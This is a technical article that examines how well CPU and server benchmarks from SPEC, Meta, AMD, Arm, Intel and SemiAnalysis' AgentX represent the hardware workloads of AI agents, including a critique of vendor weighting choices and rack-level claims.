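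The developers tried to include a language model. They tested llama.cpp, a program that runs such models on ordinary processors, but had to remove the code written for particular chips so that every machine could run the same version. The program then spent 95% of its time in one inefficient loop and no longer behaved as it does in normal use. Different systems also produced different output, so the developers recorded the model's tokens in advance and fed them back in during the test. They eventually dropped the program. The suite still includes Marian and a small neural network in a chess program, but neither resembles the model behind an agent.

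### Equal work on every machine

The problem with llama.cpp follows from SPEC's central requirement that every machine do the same work. Madhav and colleagues replaced sources of random numbers with generators that always produce the same sequence. They switched off one stage of a program that builds 3D meshes because the number of repetitions could vary by 30% between systems. For a puzzle solver, they chose problems with no solution so that no machine could finish early by finding one.

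An agent creates the variation that these changes remove, because it can take a different number of steps each time it attempts the same task. If a second attempt ran on a new processor and finished sooner, the tester could not tell whether the processor was faster or the agent had taken fewer steps. Averaging over many runs would help but take longer. SPEC avoids the problem by fixing the steps in advance, which makes its results highly repeatable but means they don't measure how well an agent chooses its steps.

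SPEC also decides in advance what each program should output. It compares the output with a reference result, allowing for small numerical differences, and a match shows that the machine calculated correctly. The login task is much harder to check because its grader has to accept any repair that works, including ones the grader's author never thought of.

### The precedent of data-center services

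Meta has found that a good general benchmark can be a poor guide to performance on a particular workload. *Workload Behavior Driven Memory Subsystem Design for Hyperscale* (2023), a paper on Meta's cloud services, called SPEC a "bad proxy" for server performance in data centers. *DCPerf* (Su, Dhanotia and colleagues, 2025) later reported that projections from SPEC CPU 2017 overestimated the performance of Meta's newest server on the company's real services by 28%.

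They attribute the gap to the kind of program in the suite. SPEC CPU 2017 represents single programs that do a lot of calculation, whereas Meta runs thousands of services that constantly exchange messages. The company therefore built its own suite, DCPerf, with simplified versions of its main types of service. One benchmark imitates Instagram with a web application, a database and a cache. Another ranks posts for a news feed and measures how much traffic the server can handle while answering 95% of requests within half a second. The team compared the benchmarks with the real services on measures such as cache misses and power use, then adjusted the benchmarks to reduce the differences.

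DCPerf's projections were within 3.3% of real performance across four generations of servers with 36 to 176 cores. Meta had tuned the suite to its own services, so a company with different software might see larger errors. The comparison with SPEC is still useful because Meta judged both suites by how well they predicted the performance of software it ran.

The 28% error is for the 2017 suite and may not apply to SPEC CPU 2026. Li and colleagues compared the two suites on nine machines and found that the new integer rate programs miss the processor's instruction cache about twice as often as the old ones, which makes them more like data-center software. DCPerf's miss rate is still nearly eight times higher than that of the new programs.

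The same study contains the best case for using SPEC CPU 2026 to represent agents. Li and colleagues ran a coding agent and a web-search agent on two sets of tasks each, and took 19 measurements of every program, such as cache misses and instructions per cycle. By these measures, the agents' software was about as similar to its nearest SPEC program as SPEC programs are to one another. The Python interpreter was among the closest matches. The researchers conclude that the suite is a "ready-made evaluation proxy" for agents.

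The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The team measured only the software that coordinates the agent, not the server running the model. Most of the measurements are also rates per instruction or per cycle, so they show little about time spent waiting for the network. The results suggest that a processor that runs these SPEC programs efficiently will also run the coordinating software efficiently. They don't show whether SPEC scores predict how much sooner an agent finishes its work. Testing that would require the kind of check against real workloads that Meta carried out. The TPC database tests and web-server tests that AMD reuses as proxies for agents would need the same check.

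### Why keep a test with no agent in it

When Meta released DCPerf, it was using the suite alongside SPEC CPU to choose server configurations (Meta, 2024). Madhav and colleagues compare SPEC CPU to a tape measure, a tool that leaves the user to decide what to measure, and this is a fair description of its value for agents. An engineer who wants to know whether a new processor or compiler makes Python faster needs a test in which nothing else changes, which a live agent cannot provide. Li and colleagues, for example, showed that moving from GCC 13 to GCC 15 made the integer rate programs 8% faster.

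An operator can use Amdahl's law to estimate how much such a result would speed up an agent. If compiling takes 20% of a coding agent's running time and a new processor runs the GCC benchmark 1.5 times as fast, the agent would run only about 1.07 times as fast, assuming its own compiling speeds up by the same amount.

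## AMD's processor suite: standing in for an agent with ordinary server programs

In July 2026 the chipmaker AMD published a set of processor tests meant to represent the work that surrounds an agent's model. *Agentic AI: AMD EPYC 9005 CPUs Wins Today* (AMD, 2026) reports that AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 scored 82% higher than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, and that its new 256-core EPYC 9996 scored 174% higher. The tests are component proxies because they run a web server, databases, a search library and some recorded commands, without an agent. AMD decided how much each test counts towards the overall score.

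Operators have good reason to care about CPUs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TideSand*, totaled the cost of running agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total with the model GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. Whether AMD's score helps operators facing such costs depends on what ran in each test and how AMD combined the results.

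### Nine stages, five tiers

AMD divides an agent's work into nine stages, from the gateway that receives a request to the text stream that returns the answer. It leaves out the reasoning stage, where a large model usually runs on GPUs, and groups the other eight into five tiers.

| Tier | What runs | Published measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and streaming | The NGINX web server, with a program that floods it with requests | Requests per second |
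| Assembling context, planning and verification | TPCx-AI (a machine-learning benchmark), a tokenizer and a small language model | TPCx-AI use cases per minute |
| Retrieval | FAISS, a library that searches for similar items | Queries per second |
| Enterprise tools | The MySQL, Redis and MongoDB databases | Average throughput |
| Short-lived tools | Commands recorded from agent sessions | Average of sessions and documents per second |

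In the gateway tier, even the slowest machine handled about 10 million requests per second. The agent with the faster server in the earlier example sends 240 requests an hour, so it would take about 150 million such agents to produce that much traffic. Real gateways also check permissions and hold connections open while answers arrive, so their capacity is much lower. Even so, few operators are likely to find that the gateway limits their agents, although it accounts for a fifth of AMD's score.

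The enterprise tier is easier to connect with real agents, because a customer-service agent that looks up a booking has to query a database. MySQL handles long analytical queries and short transactions, Redis reads and writes small items in memory, and MongoDB stores documents. AMD ran these tests one after another inside virtual machines. But the queries come from standard database tests, and an agent may write less efficient ones.

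### Replaying an agent's commands

The short-lived tools tier comes closest to an agent's behavior. AMD gave a frontier model (one of the most capable available) a task and recorded the completed run. It then extracted the commands and tool calls into a script, in their original order, and replayed that script word for word on each processor. There are five kinds of script, which AMD calls personas:

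- **Development** searches and edits files with common programmers' tools such as grep and git.
- **Context compaction** compresses, decompresses and compares files.
- **Security** computes digital fingerprints and signatures.
- **Media** edits images.
- **RAG ingestion** reads PDF files and prepares them for a search index. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents for a model to use in its answer.

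The second name is confusing. This persona uses file-compression programs such as gzip, whose output a model cannot read, rather than shortening an agent's history as a harness does.

All five personas run at once in equal numbers. AMD adds single-threaded workers until total throughput stops rising, running each load level for 180 seconds.

Suppose AMD had recorded the login repair described earlier. The script would run the two tests, make the first edit, run the tests again, make the second edit and run them a third time. The original agent made its second edit because the null test was still failing. The replay would make that edit even if the first one had already fixed both problems. No model reads the test results, so the replay fails the working test for agent behaviour.

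In return, AMD gets the same work on every machine. By contrast, when Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, gave a coding agent identical requests twice with the same random seed, the number of model calls per request differed by an average of 12.9 between runs. There is also more reason to think the recorded commands represent agents than to think most of SPEC CPU 2026 does, because an agent chose the commands. But AMD chose the tasks, and the equal split between personas is not based on a count of what users ask agents to do.

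A fixed script also doesn't reproduce the timing of an agent's work, which comes in short bursts separated by idle waits for the model. AMD describes no such pauses, and its workers keep the processor saturated. The number of sessions per second therefore doesn't measure how many agents a server can support. A server could host many more agents than busy workers, until too many agents start a heavy command at once.

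Such collisions can change what an agent does, as well as how long it takes. In the AlgoTune benchmark, agents try to make programs faster by timing several candidates and using the timings to choose between them. *TideSand* reports that when sandboxes competed for the processor, final scores rose on some tasks and fell on others. A replayed script would run the same commands however misleading the timings became.

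### What the planning figure contains

AMD names three workloads for the planning and verification tier: a tokenizer, which converts text to tokens; a small language model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters), which represents routing and checking; and TPCx-AI, which represents the coordination of a whole AI pipeline. Only the tokenizer and the small model resemble something an agent system does at this stage.

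AMD published no results for the tokenizer or the small model. Its note on this tier gives only TPCx-AI scores, so readers cannot tell whether the other two workloads influenced the tier's result at all. A less important problem is that the printed ratios don't quite match the scores beside them. For the EPYC 9965, dividing the median score by the Xeon's gives 1.98, but AMD prints 2.01. For the EPYC 9996, the figures are 3.42 and 3.45. In the other four tiers, every ratio matches the published results. The differences are too small to affect the overall score, and AMD may have calculated the ratios from something other than the medians.

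TPCx-AI has little to do with planning. It comes from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body best known for database benchmarks, which describes it as a test of machine-learning and data-science platforms. Its ten use cases include spam detection, sales forecasting and speech transcription. In each, the computer prepares data, trains a model and then applies it, whereas an agent doesn't train a model when it decides which tool to call.

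*TPCx-AI under the Microscope* (Tolovski, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2026) measured how long each stage of the benchmark takes. Training took 71.8% of the run, and loading, which copies the data into place, took 0.1%. The score is based on the geometric mean of four times: loading, training, serving models one at a time and serving them in parallel. Halving the loading time would therefore raise the score as much as halving the training time.

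At scale factor 30, the data size AMD used, the main bottleneck was a single model that predicts hard-drive failures. When Tolovski and colleagues replaced its learning method with one better suited to large datasets, the whole benchmark's score rose by 87%. They used different servers and, unlike AMD, did not run many copies of the benchmark at once, so the proportions may not be exactly the same in AMD's tests. But a processor's result in this tier could depend heavily on how fast it trains the hard-drive model, which is a poor predictor of how fast it will help an agent plan.

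### One score from five ratios

AMD divides each processor's result by the Xeon's and takes the geometric mean of the five ratios. It also tested Graviton5, Amazon's 192-core server processor, and the EPYC 9755, which has 128 cores like the Xeon. The last row below leaves out retrieval and averages the other four tiers.

| Tier (Xeon 6980P = 1) | Graviton5 | EPYC 9755 | EPYC 9965 | EPYC 9996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
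| Gateway and streaming | 1.51 | 1.76 | 2.39 | 2.83 |
| Planning and verification | 1.41 | 1.54 | 2.01 | 3.45 |
| Retrieval | 0.38 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 2.38 |
| Enterprise tools | 1.31 | 1.11 | 1.69 | 2.65 |
| Short-lived tools | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| **All five tiers** | **1.08** | **1.36** | **1.82** | **2.74** |
| **Without retrieval** | **1.41** | **1.41** | **1.92** | **2.84** |

For Graviton5, the calculation is

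$$\left(1.51 \times 1.41 \times 0.38 \times 1.31 \times 1.41\right)^{1/5} \approx 1.08$$

Graviton5 beats the Xeon by at least 31% in four tiers, but the fifth, retrieval, reduces its overall lead to 8%. Without retrieval, Graviton5 leads the Xeon by 41% and matches the EPYC 9755, while the EPYC 9965's lead over Graviton5 falls from 68% to 36%.

AMD had a sound reason to use a geometric mean. The textbook extract *Choosing the Right Mean* explains that an ordinary average of ratios depends on which computer is the reference. In AMD's figures, if the Xeon is the reference, Graviton5's five ratios average 1.20, so Graviton5 looks 20% faster. If Graviton5 is the reference, the Xeon's ratios average about 1.10, so the Xeon looks 10% faster. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, but someone still has to decide how much each tier should count.

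AMD gave every tier the same weight, 20% of the score. The retrieval tier contains one search test, while the enterprise and short-lived tiers contain five tests each. Doubling the speed of the search test would raise the overall score by 15%. Doubling the speed of the development persona, which covers the file searches and edits that make up much of a coding agent's work, would raise it by about 3%. A company whose agents write software would probably want those proportions reversed. Raising the retrieval weight instead, from 20% to just over 26%, would put Graviton5 behind the Xeon.

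Weights can instead come from a measured workload. SPEC's graphics group, for example, tells people who assemble a set of tests to weight each one by its percentage of the time. For a buyer who wants to know how much work a processor can get through, the following formula is more direct. If tier $i$ takes a share $w_i$ of the Xeon's processor time, and another processor has a throughput ratio of $r_i$ in that tier, its capacity for the same mix of work relative to the Xeon's is

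$$C = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / r_i}$$

If the Xeon spends equal time on all five tiers, Graviton5's capacity is 0.91 times the Xeon's, even though its geometric mean is higher. If retrieval takes only 5% of the time and the other tiers share the rest equally, the figure is 1.24. The two processors have equal capacity when retrieval takes about 15%. AMD publishes no time shares for real agents, so its equal weights are an assumption about the workload. Other weights would also be assumptions unless an operator had measured them.

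The formula measures the capacity of a full processor, not the speed of one agent. The EPYC 9965 completes 1.67 times as many short-lived sessions as the Xeon, but it also has 1.5 times as many cores. Most of the gain could come from running more sessions at once, with each finishing only slightly sooner. Putting 1.67 into Amdahl's law would therefore overstate the time an individual user saves.

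### Why one retrieval test counts for so much

The settings of one search test matter because that test can move Graviton5's overall lead from 41% to 8%. It searches SIFT1M, a collection of a million lists of 128 numbers that describe features of images. FAISS sorts the lists into 4,096 clusters, so each query checks only the nearest ones, and compresses every number to four bits. The compressed collection is about 64 megabytes. The smaller of the two document collections in the Georgia Tech and Intel study was 115 gigabytes, roughly 1,800 times as large. A company searching millions of documents could therefore put much more strain on memory than AMD's test did.

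The search method also suits Intel and AMD processors. FAISS calculates distances by looking up values in a small table, and the "fast scan" version that AMD used keeps the table in the processor's registers, its fastest storage. *ARM 4-bit PQ* (Matsui, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2022) explains that Intel and AMD chips could look up 32 values with one instruction. Arm-based chips, such as Amazon's Graviton series, usually had registers half as wide and needed two instructions. The researchers wrote an Arm version ten times as fast as the ordinary method and added it to FAISS, but their early comparison still suggested that Intel's chip gave better value.

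Which processor is fastest depends on the search settings. *Bang for the Buck* (Kuffo and Boncz, 2025) compared cloud processors on several kinds of FAISS search. With uncompressed text data, Graviton4, an Arm chip, answered 24.2 queries per second and an Intel Sapphire Rapids processor answered 13.3. With each number compressed to eight bits, Graviton4 fell to 11.7 and the Intel chip rose to 28.9. With one bit per number, Graviton4 led again, with 529 queries per second to the Intel chip's 421. These reversals were largely due to software. FAISS had efficient Arm code for one-bit data but unpacked eight-bit data on Arm with slow, general-purpose code.

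Kuffo and Boncz did not test Graviton5 or AMD's exact index, so their results can't be used to correct the 0.38. But they make it risky to treat that figure as Graviton5's speed at retrieval in general. The figure is relevant to a buyer who plans to use the same index, but any other index needs its own test.

### What the suite leaves out

The largest omission is the reasoning tier, which AMD calls central to agentic AI. AMD justifies leaving it out by asserting that its GPUs already lead in this work, but gives no figures. In most of the loop-based agents in the earlier measurements, inference took more time than tools did. A buyer could therefore double the throughput of every tier in the suite and see little change in how quickly an agent replies.

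The suite also doesn't link one tier to the next. Another AMD article, *Agentic AI Isn't One Workload*, describes an agent that "verifies the output and decides whether to loop again or exit", but the suite's verification tier makes no such decision. There is no success rate because no agent attempts a task.

**Network and disk limits** are also missing because AMD designed the tests so that bandwidth would not affect the results. That is sensible for comparing processors, but AMD says in the same post that I/O and data movement are often "equally as important as computation". An agent that waits for a web page or a slow disk would gain much less from a new processor than the scores suggest.

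AMD also describes each persona as a worker process and does not mention starting a sandbox for it. If an operator creates a new sandbox for every task, start-up time of the kind *AgentCgroup* measured could matter more than the speed of grep.

### Disclosure and interest

AMD discloses more than many vendors. It lists the processors, memory speeds, operating system and most software versions, and it publishes the ratio for every tier as well as the average. Outsiders need the per-tier ratios to see how much of Graviton5's score depends on retrieval. AMD also warns that Graviton5 ran as a rented cloud machine with default settings, so the comparison with physical servers may not be exact.

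AMD states that its database results come from modified versions of two TPC benchmarks and are not comparable with published TPC results, which must go through an audit or review. Its note on TPCx-AI has no such warning and reports scores in AIUCpm, the benchmark's official unit, although AMD's product page for the EPYC 9005 series calls a test at the same scale a "TPCx-AI derivative". TPC's fair-use guide (2019) requires a disclaimer for derived tests and bars them from using official metrics, so the TPCx-AI figures appear to fall short of the rules that AMD followed for its database tests.

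AMD makes three of the five processors in the comparison, chose the tests with its customers and partners, and ran them itself. It published the results on 23 July 2026, the day it launched its next generation of AI hardware. An earlier AMD comparison of whole server racks also used "established benchmarks as proxies" for agent work.

None of this makes the measurements wrong, but it may have influenced which ones AMD put first. The headline lead of 82% compares a 192-core AMD processor with a 128-core Intel Xeon. Only the notes mention that AMD's own 128-core processor, the EPYC 9755, leads the same Xeon by 36%. The post gives no prices or energy measurements, so buyers cannot use it to tell which processor offers the most performance for their money.

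## Arm's processor method: component tests, whole tasks and results per rack

In October 2026 the chip designer Arm published a method for testing processors that run agents' work. Unlike AMD's July suite, it includes the time needed to start a sandbox and runs based on whole tasks. Arm developed the method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, according to Uko (2026), in *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack of AMD*. The first results favor Arm's own processor, the AGI CPU. A rack (a cabinet of servers) filled with these chips does 1.99 times as much work as one filled with AMD's EPYC 9755, but a single chip does only about 20% more. The rest of the lead comes from fitting more servers into the rack.

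Arm's AGI CPU is a general-purpose processor with up to 136 cores. Arm launched it in March 2026, after 35 years of designing processors for other companies to make.

### Components and whole tasks

Ravi Malhotra, who heads Arm's cloud AI solutions architecture, explained the method at a press briefing on 22 October. *智能体AI重写CPU考卷* (陶, 2026), an article about the briefing on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that he divided agents into five kinds of use: software engineering, enterprise automation, scientific research, personal assistants and robotics. A coding agent may compile and test code for long stretches, so the speed of each agent matters most. A personal assistant's tasks, such as opening a web page or looking up a record, take little time, but a company may run many assistants at once, so total throughput matters more.

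Arm's method combines component tests with end-to-end tests. 郑 reports in *GPU被CPU拖慢？* that the components include web servers, databases, model serving and sandboxes. The end-to-end tests draw on agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench (a set of repairs to real software) and Terminal-Bench. Malhotra uses both because component tests can't show how the parts work together, which is a weakness of AMD's suite.

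Arm tested starting a sandbox from scratch, starting one that is already partly prepared, and running several on the same core. It reports that the AGI CPU creates sandboxes up to 45% faster than AMD's EPYC 9965. The rack comparison uses a different AMD chip, the EPYC 9755, so this figure can't be added to the other results.

Arm advises customers to decide which of the five uses is closest to their own and look at the relevant tests. It recommends no weights for the uses, and this approach is better than AMD's equal weights. But Arm's headline figure of 1.99 is an average over seven workloads, and any average gives each workload some weight, so a customer who follows Arm's advice should ignore that figure.

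The end-to-end tests Malhotra named also cover few of the five uses. He described both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench as software development, but told reporters that the AGI CPU's advantages stand out most in customer support, supply chains and personal assistance. His evidence for those areas comes mainly from component tests.

### Whether an agent took part

SWE-bench normally measures the share of software problems that an agent fixes. Arm's comparison uses the name for a measure of processor performance. The AGI CPU leads by 13% on that measure, which does not mean that agents running on it fixed 13% more problems.

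The published accounts of the briefing don't make clear whether a live model chose the commands in these runs. Arm could have connected a model to each processor and let it attempt the tasks. It could also have replayed commands from earlier attempts, as AMD did, or run only the software tests that SWE-bench uses to grade a repair. All three methods would run SWE-bench material on the processor, but only the first would pass the working test for agent behavior.

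If Arm used a live model, the amount of work would vary between runs, so supporting the 13% figure would require repeated runs and a success rate for each machine. If Arm used a replay, the 13% would be the result of a component proxy.

Arm's *From tokens to tasks*, an essay on its website, argues that performance should be measured per completed task. It gives the example of a developer who cares whether the agent found the bug and wrote a correct patch. The essay proposes measures such as cost per completed task. The October figures would come much closer to measuring performance this way if Arm had also published success rates and costs.

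### From 20% per chip to double per rack

Arm's rack comparison gives both processors the same power budget. If a rack holds $n$ servers and each does an amount of work $w$, the ratio between two racks is

$$\frac{n_{\text{Arm}}\,w_{\text{Arm}}}{n_{\text{AMD}}\,w_{\text{AMD}}} = \frac{n_{\text{Arm}}}{n_{\text{AMD}}} \times \frac{w_{\text{Arm}}}{w_{\text{AMD}}}$$

The Arm rack's lead is 1.99 times in total and about 1.2 times per chip, so it must hold about 1.66 times as many chips as the AMD rack. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (2026), a short report on a Hungarian hardware site, a 24-kilowatt rack has room for 21 to 23 Arm servers or 13 AMD servers. If both types of server hold the same number of chips, the Arm rack holds between 1.62 and 1.77 times as many, which is consistent with the 1.66 estimate.

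Small assumptions can change that ratio. The AMD servers are rated at 1,700 watts each, so 13 of them draw 22.1 kilowatts. A fourteenth would raise the total to 23.8 kilowatts, still within the limit if the other equipment in the rack needed almost no power. With 22 Arm servers, the ratio would then fall from 1.69 to 1.57.

The same site gives the per-chip results for four of the seven workloads. The last column below multiplies each by 1.66.

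| Workload | Arm chip relative to AMD chip | Arm rack relative to AMD rack |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, which sorts text into categories | 1.97 | 3.27 |
| SWE-bench | 1.13 | 1.88 |
| Milvus, a database for similarity search | 0.95 | 1.58 |
| MySQL | 0.88 | 1.46 |

Arm's chip is slower than AMD's at both database tests, but an Arm rack still far outperforms an AMD rack. The racks would tie if Arm's chip did 40% less work than AMD's. Arm reports its category results only per rack, at about 1.7 times AMD's for tools, 2.2 times for reasoning and planning (which includes vector databases and caches) and 2.0 times for the end-to-end tests. These figures don't show that AMD's chip was faster at the database tests.

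The lead per chip also depends heavily on fastText. Without it, the lead would average roughly 7% to 10% across the other six workloads, depending on which kind of average Arm used.

Comparing racks is still reasonable. Malhotra argues that a comparison of two chips leaves out energy efficiency and the number of servers that fit in a rack, and many data centers run out of power before floor space. For those operators, the 1.99 is a useful measure of work per watt. But filling the rack means buying about 1.7 times as many servers. If an Arm server cost the same as an AMD server, the operator would get only about 20% more work per dollar of hardware. The rack advantage also shrinks to about 20% where space is the limit and the servers are the same size.

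Arm's 20% lead per chip is over the EPYC 9755, which belongs to AMD's Turin generation, described by Techzine as "outgoing". In AMD's July suite, the newer EPYC 9996 scored about twice as high as the 9755. AMD's tests differed from Arm's, so the two results can't be combined, but Arm would probably not keep its lead against the newer processor.

AMD's suite reverses the ranking for a similar Arm design. Amazon's Graviton5 uses the same type of core as the AGI CPU, yet it scored 21% below the EPYC 9755 in that suite, mostly because of the search test. Graviton5 and the AGI CPU differ in other respects, but the vendors' choice of tests could easily account for a gap of this size.

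### Why a count of agents needs a time limit

Vendors also often report how many agents a processor can support. This number means little by itself, because a processor can accept more agents almost indefinitely if longer waits are acceptable.

Suppose each of $N$ agents sharing one core sends a command that needs $D$ seconds of processing. After the command finishes, the agent spends $Z$ seconds waiting for the model before it sends the next one. The average time $R$ from sending a command to getting its result cannot be shorter than

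$$R \geq \max(D,\; N D - Z)$$

If $D$ is 2 seconds and $Z$ is 8 seconds, five agents could in principle take turns without delay, with each command finishing in 2 seconds. With ten agents, the average is at least 12 seconds, and with 50 it is at least 92 seconds. The core completes at most 1,800 commands an hour in each case, so the extra agents lengthen the wait without increasing the work done. An operator who wants results within 4 seconds on average can run at most six agents on this core, or ten if 12 seconds is acceptable. Real commands arrive unevenly, which makes the delays longer.

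Malhotra made the same point about Arm's end-to-end tests. He said one or two agents per core may be enough for software development, and adding more could make responses slower than customers were promised. Office and personal assistants need less processing, so more of them can share a core. 陶 does not report the time limit behind these figures, which another tester would need to reproduce them.

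Intel's *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, by Eibschitz Segal, bases its whole argument on this limit. It cites an analysis of 739 Claude Code conversations, in which CPU processing and waiting took less than 1% of the total delay for a single request but up to 15% with 32 requests at once. Most of the increase came from scheduling and queueing.

Intel therefore proposes to measure "delivered agents per rack", the number of agents' jobs that a rack can reliably complete within limits on delay, quality, power and cost:

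$$\text{delivered} = \text{theoretical} \times \text{routing} \times \text{balance} \times \text{offload}$$

The first term is the number of agents that the rack's processors and memory could support in theory. The second reflects how well the system assigns work to machines, and the third reflects losses from bottlenecks and queues. The fourth accounts for capacity gained by moving tasks such as compression to dedicated circuits. Intel's Xeon processors include such circuits, while Arm left them out of the AGI CPU to save power, so the formula highlights an Intel strength. An operator can compare two racks without these terms by counting the jobs that each finishes on time.

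Eibschitz Segal asks every vendor, Intel included, to state the number of agents running at once, the time limit and the losses between theoretical and delivered capacity. This is a good rule, and stricter than the one Arm or AMD follows in its headline figures. But her article gives no agents-per-rack result for any Intel processor. Intel plans to report one from "real agentic traces", with a limit that 99% of requests must meet. If it replays those traces, the result won't measure the quality of the agents' work, which is part of Intel's own definition.

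### Who ran the tests

The research firm Signal65 produced the report comparing Arm's and AMD's chips, but accounts of its role conflict. Arm's product page credits the result to "independent testing", while a footnote describes the results as tested and validated by Signal65 "in collaboration with Arm". According to HardverFokusz.hu, Signal65 confirmed the results without running its own hardware tests, but the site is a weak source, since it gives the wrong year for the chip's launch. *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手* (彦秋, 2026) reports that Malhotra presented the work at the briefing as independent research with third-party verification.

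Signal65 runs its own tests in other projects. For *Improving AI Inference with AMD EPYC Host CPUs* (2026), its staff compared two nearly identical GPU servers with different CPUs. Whether they also ran the tests for Arm matters more than whether the report is called "independent", because checking a client's spreadsheet would not reveal a badly configured AMD server. Arm does not state on its product page who paid for the report.

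Arm's partners are not neutral either. TechSpot describes Meta as the AGI CPU's lead partner and co-developer, and Arm lists OpenAI among the first companies to use the chip. So two of Arm's three partners had already chosen the processor that came out ahead, though there was good reason to consult them about a method because they know what large agent systems need.

| Comparison | Who produced it | Basis |
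|---|---|---|
| AGI CPU and EPYC 9755, October | Arm and Signal65 | Tests of chips, then a model of a 24 kW rack |
| AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, June | AMD | Projection for a 100 kW rack |
| Vera and existing AMD and Intel chips, May | Phoronix, a technology site | Tests that Nvidia apparently considered representative |
| Delivered agents per rack | Intel | Proposed measure, with no result yet |

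The June projection in the second row appears in *There's no such thing as an agentic CPU* (Mann, 2026), an opinion article in The Register. AMD estimated that its 256-core Venice processors, which were not yet on sale, would deliver 3.3 times as much throughput per rack as Nvidia's 88-core Vera. The company was responding to the Phoronix tests, in which Vera beat AMD's EPYC 9575F by 10% overall. Each company favors the measure that suits its chip. AMD argued that the number of agents running at once matters more than the speed of each, whereas Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that agents need fast replies because the GPUs beside them are too expensive to leave idle.

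AMD's later figures also vary with the unit of comparison. Techzine reports that AMD claims a 20% lead over Vera per core, 2.2 times the throughput per processor and up to 2.8 times as many agents per watt. All three could be true at once, so which one matters most to a buyer depends on which resource is scarce.

### The dispute over "agentic" processors

Mann mainly argues that agents do not need a new kind of processor. An agent connects a model to applications that companies have run for decades. Some of those applications need fast memory, some need high clock speeds and others need many cores. Mann therefore regards the AGI CPU, Vera and Graviton5 as general-purpose processors with new marketing.

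Arm's own method supports much of this. If no two agents are alike, as Malhotra says, it is hard to see how one chip could be right for all of them. Malhotra argues that buying a different processor for each use would be impractical at scale, so most customers need a balanced chip. AMD instead recommends "a portfolio matched to the agentic workflow". Each recommendation fits what the company sells, since AMD offers a wide range of server processors and Arm offers versions of one.

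Mann is probably right that there is no special class of agentic processor, but agents can still change which ordinary chip an operator should buy. Servers that run a company's databases well could perform poorly on agents' short bursts of work and frequent sandbox start-ups, so there is reason to test them on that work.

The review site Tom's Hardware has begun its own test, which Roach (2026) presents in *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* as a first attempt to measure the throughput of agent workloads without a GPU. A test without a GPU may still include a live agent, since the model can run on a CPU or a remote server.

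## AgentX: replaying the model calls of coding agents

AgentX, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, tests the servers that run an agent's model by replaying the model calls from recorded Claude Code sessions. It leaves out the agent's tools but covers the model, which AMD's processor suite omits. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) announced version 1.0 in August and put the cost of building the dataset at more than $3 million. Operators can use the results to choose hardware and server software if their own agents make similar requests.

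### Why fixed-length prompts mislead

To answer a request, the model first processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time (prefill), then generates the reply one token at a time (decode). The server keeps some intermediate results for each processed token in a memory store called the key-value cache. This cache allows prefix reuse, in which the server skips the unchanged part of a prompt and prefills only what is new.

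Older serving tests send prompts of a fixed length. No prompt continues an earlier one, so the server has to prefill each prompt in full. The standard case in SemiAnalysis' earlier tests was 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

The median request in AgentX has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, but most of the input is history that the server has already processed. In the larger collection from which SemiAnalysis chose its sessions, 99% of the tokens came from the cache. At that rate, the server has to prefill only about 1,420 tokens of the median prompt, far fewer than in the fixed-length test, although the prompt is almost 18 times as long. At 95%, it would have to prefill about 7,100 tokens, five times as many. A test without prefix reuse can't measure this difference.

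A software fault in a server running the model DeepSeek-V4 shows how large the effect can be. The server found stored text that matched new requests but discarded more than nine in ten of the matches, because it had not kept a small piece of recent state that it needed to resume. SemiAnalysis reports that a fix raised the share of input reused on one AgentX replay from 5.6% to 96.45%. The share left to prefill fell by a factor of about 27. Independent prompts would not have exposed the fault, since they give the server nothing to match.

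The cache also takes up memory. When many long sessions are open at once, the server must move some of their stored results to slower memory or delete them and recompute them later. Yuan and colleagues reached this limit when they added agents. The Georgia Tech Systems for AI Lab warns that testing with short chats can mislead operators about how many machines they need.

Fixed-length tests still show how fast a chip and its low-level software are without the complications of caching and scheduling, and SemiAnalysis continues to run them as a baseline.

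### From a coding session to a replay

**Capture** begins when volunteers route Claude Code through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the model provider. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, the proxy records when each request arrives and finishes, how many tokens go in and out, and which conversation and subagent it belongs to. A subagent is an agent that does part of the job for the main one. Anthropic had to change Claude Code before the proxy could match requests to conversations and subagents. Requests did not previously identify the agent that sent them, so a session with several subagents looked like several unrelated conversations, according to SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads*.

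**Hashing** removes the content, so the published data contain no prompts, source code, tool arguments or tool results. The proxy divides each prompt into blocks of 64 tokens and replaces every block with a code computed from its text and the blocks before it. The median prompt has 2,219 blocks. If one request has blocks 1, 2 and 3 and the next has blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4, the matching codes show that the first 192 tokens are identical without revealing what they are.

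AIPerf, NVIDIA's program for generating test traffic, **reconstructs** the requests. It fills the blocks with invented coding text, repeating the same text wherever a session repeats a block. The lengths are close to the originals, with a median ratio of 1.004 across 135,282 requests. AIPerf then arranges the requests in a graph. The main agent's requests form a chain, and each subagent's requests form another chain that branches off and must finish before the main agent's next dependent request. Some minor requests run alongside, and no other request waits for them. The recording shows when a branch began but not which tool call started it, so the graph preserves the order and overlap of requests but not their causes.

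AgentX **warms up** the server before measuring it. If every session began with its first request, the server would start with unrealistically short prompts and an empty cache. AgentX instead picks a random point between 25% and 75% of the way through each session and loads the history into the cache by sending requests that ask for a single token. Each client's session then completes ten more requests before the one-hour measurement begins. When AgentX replays a session, it adds a unique marker so that the server cannot reuse results from the previous run.

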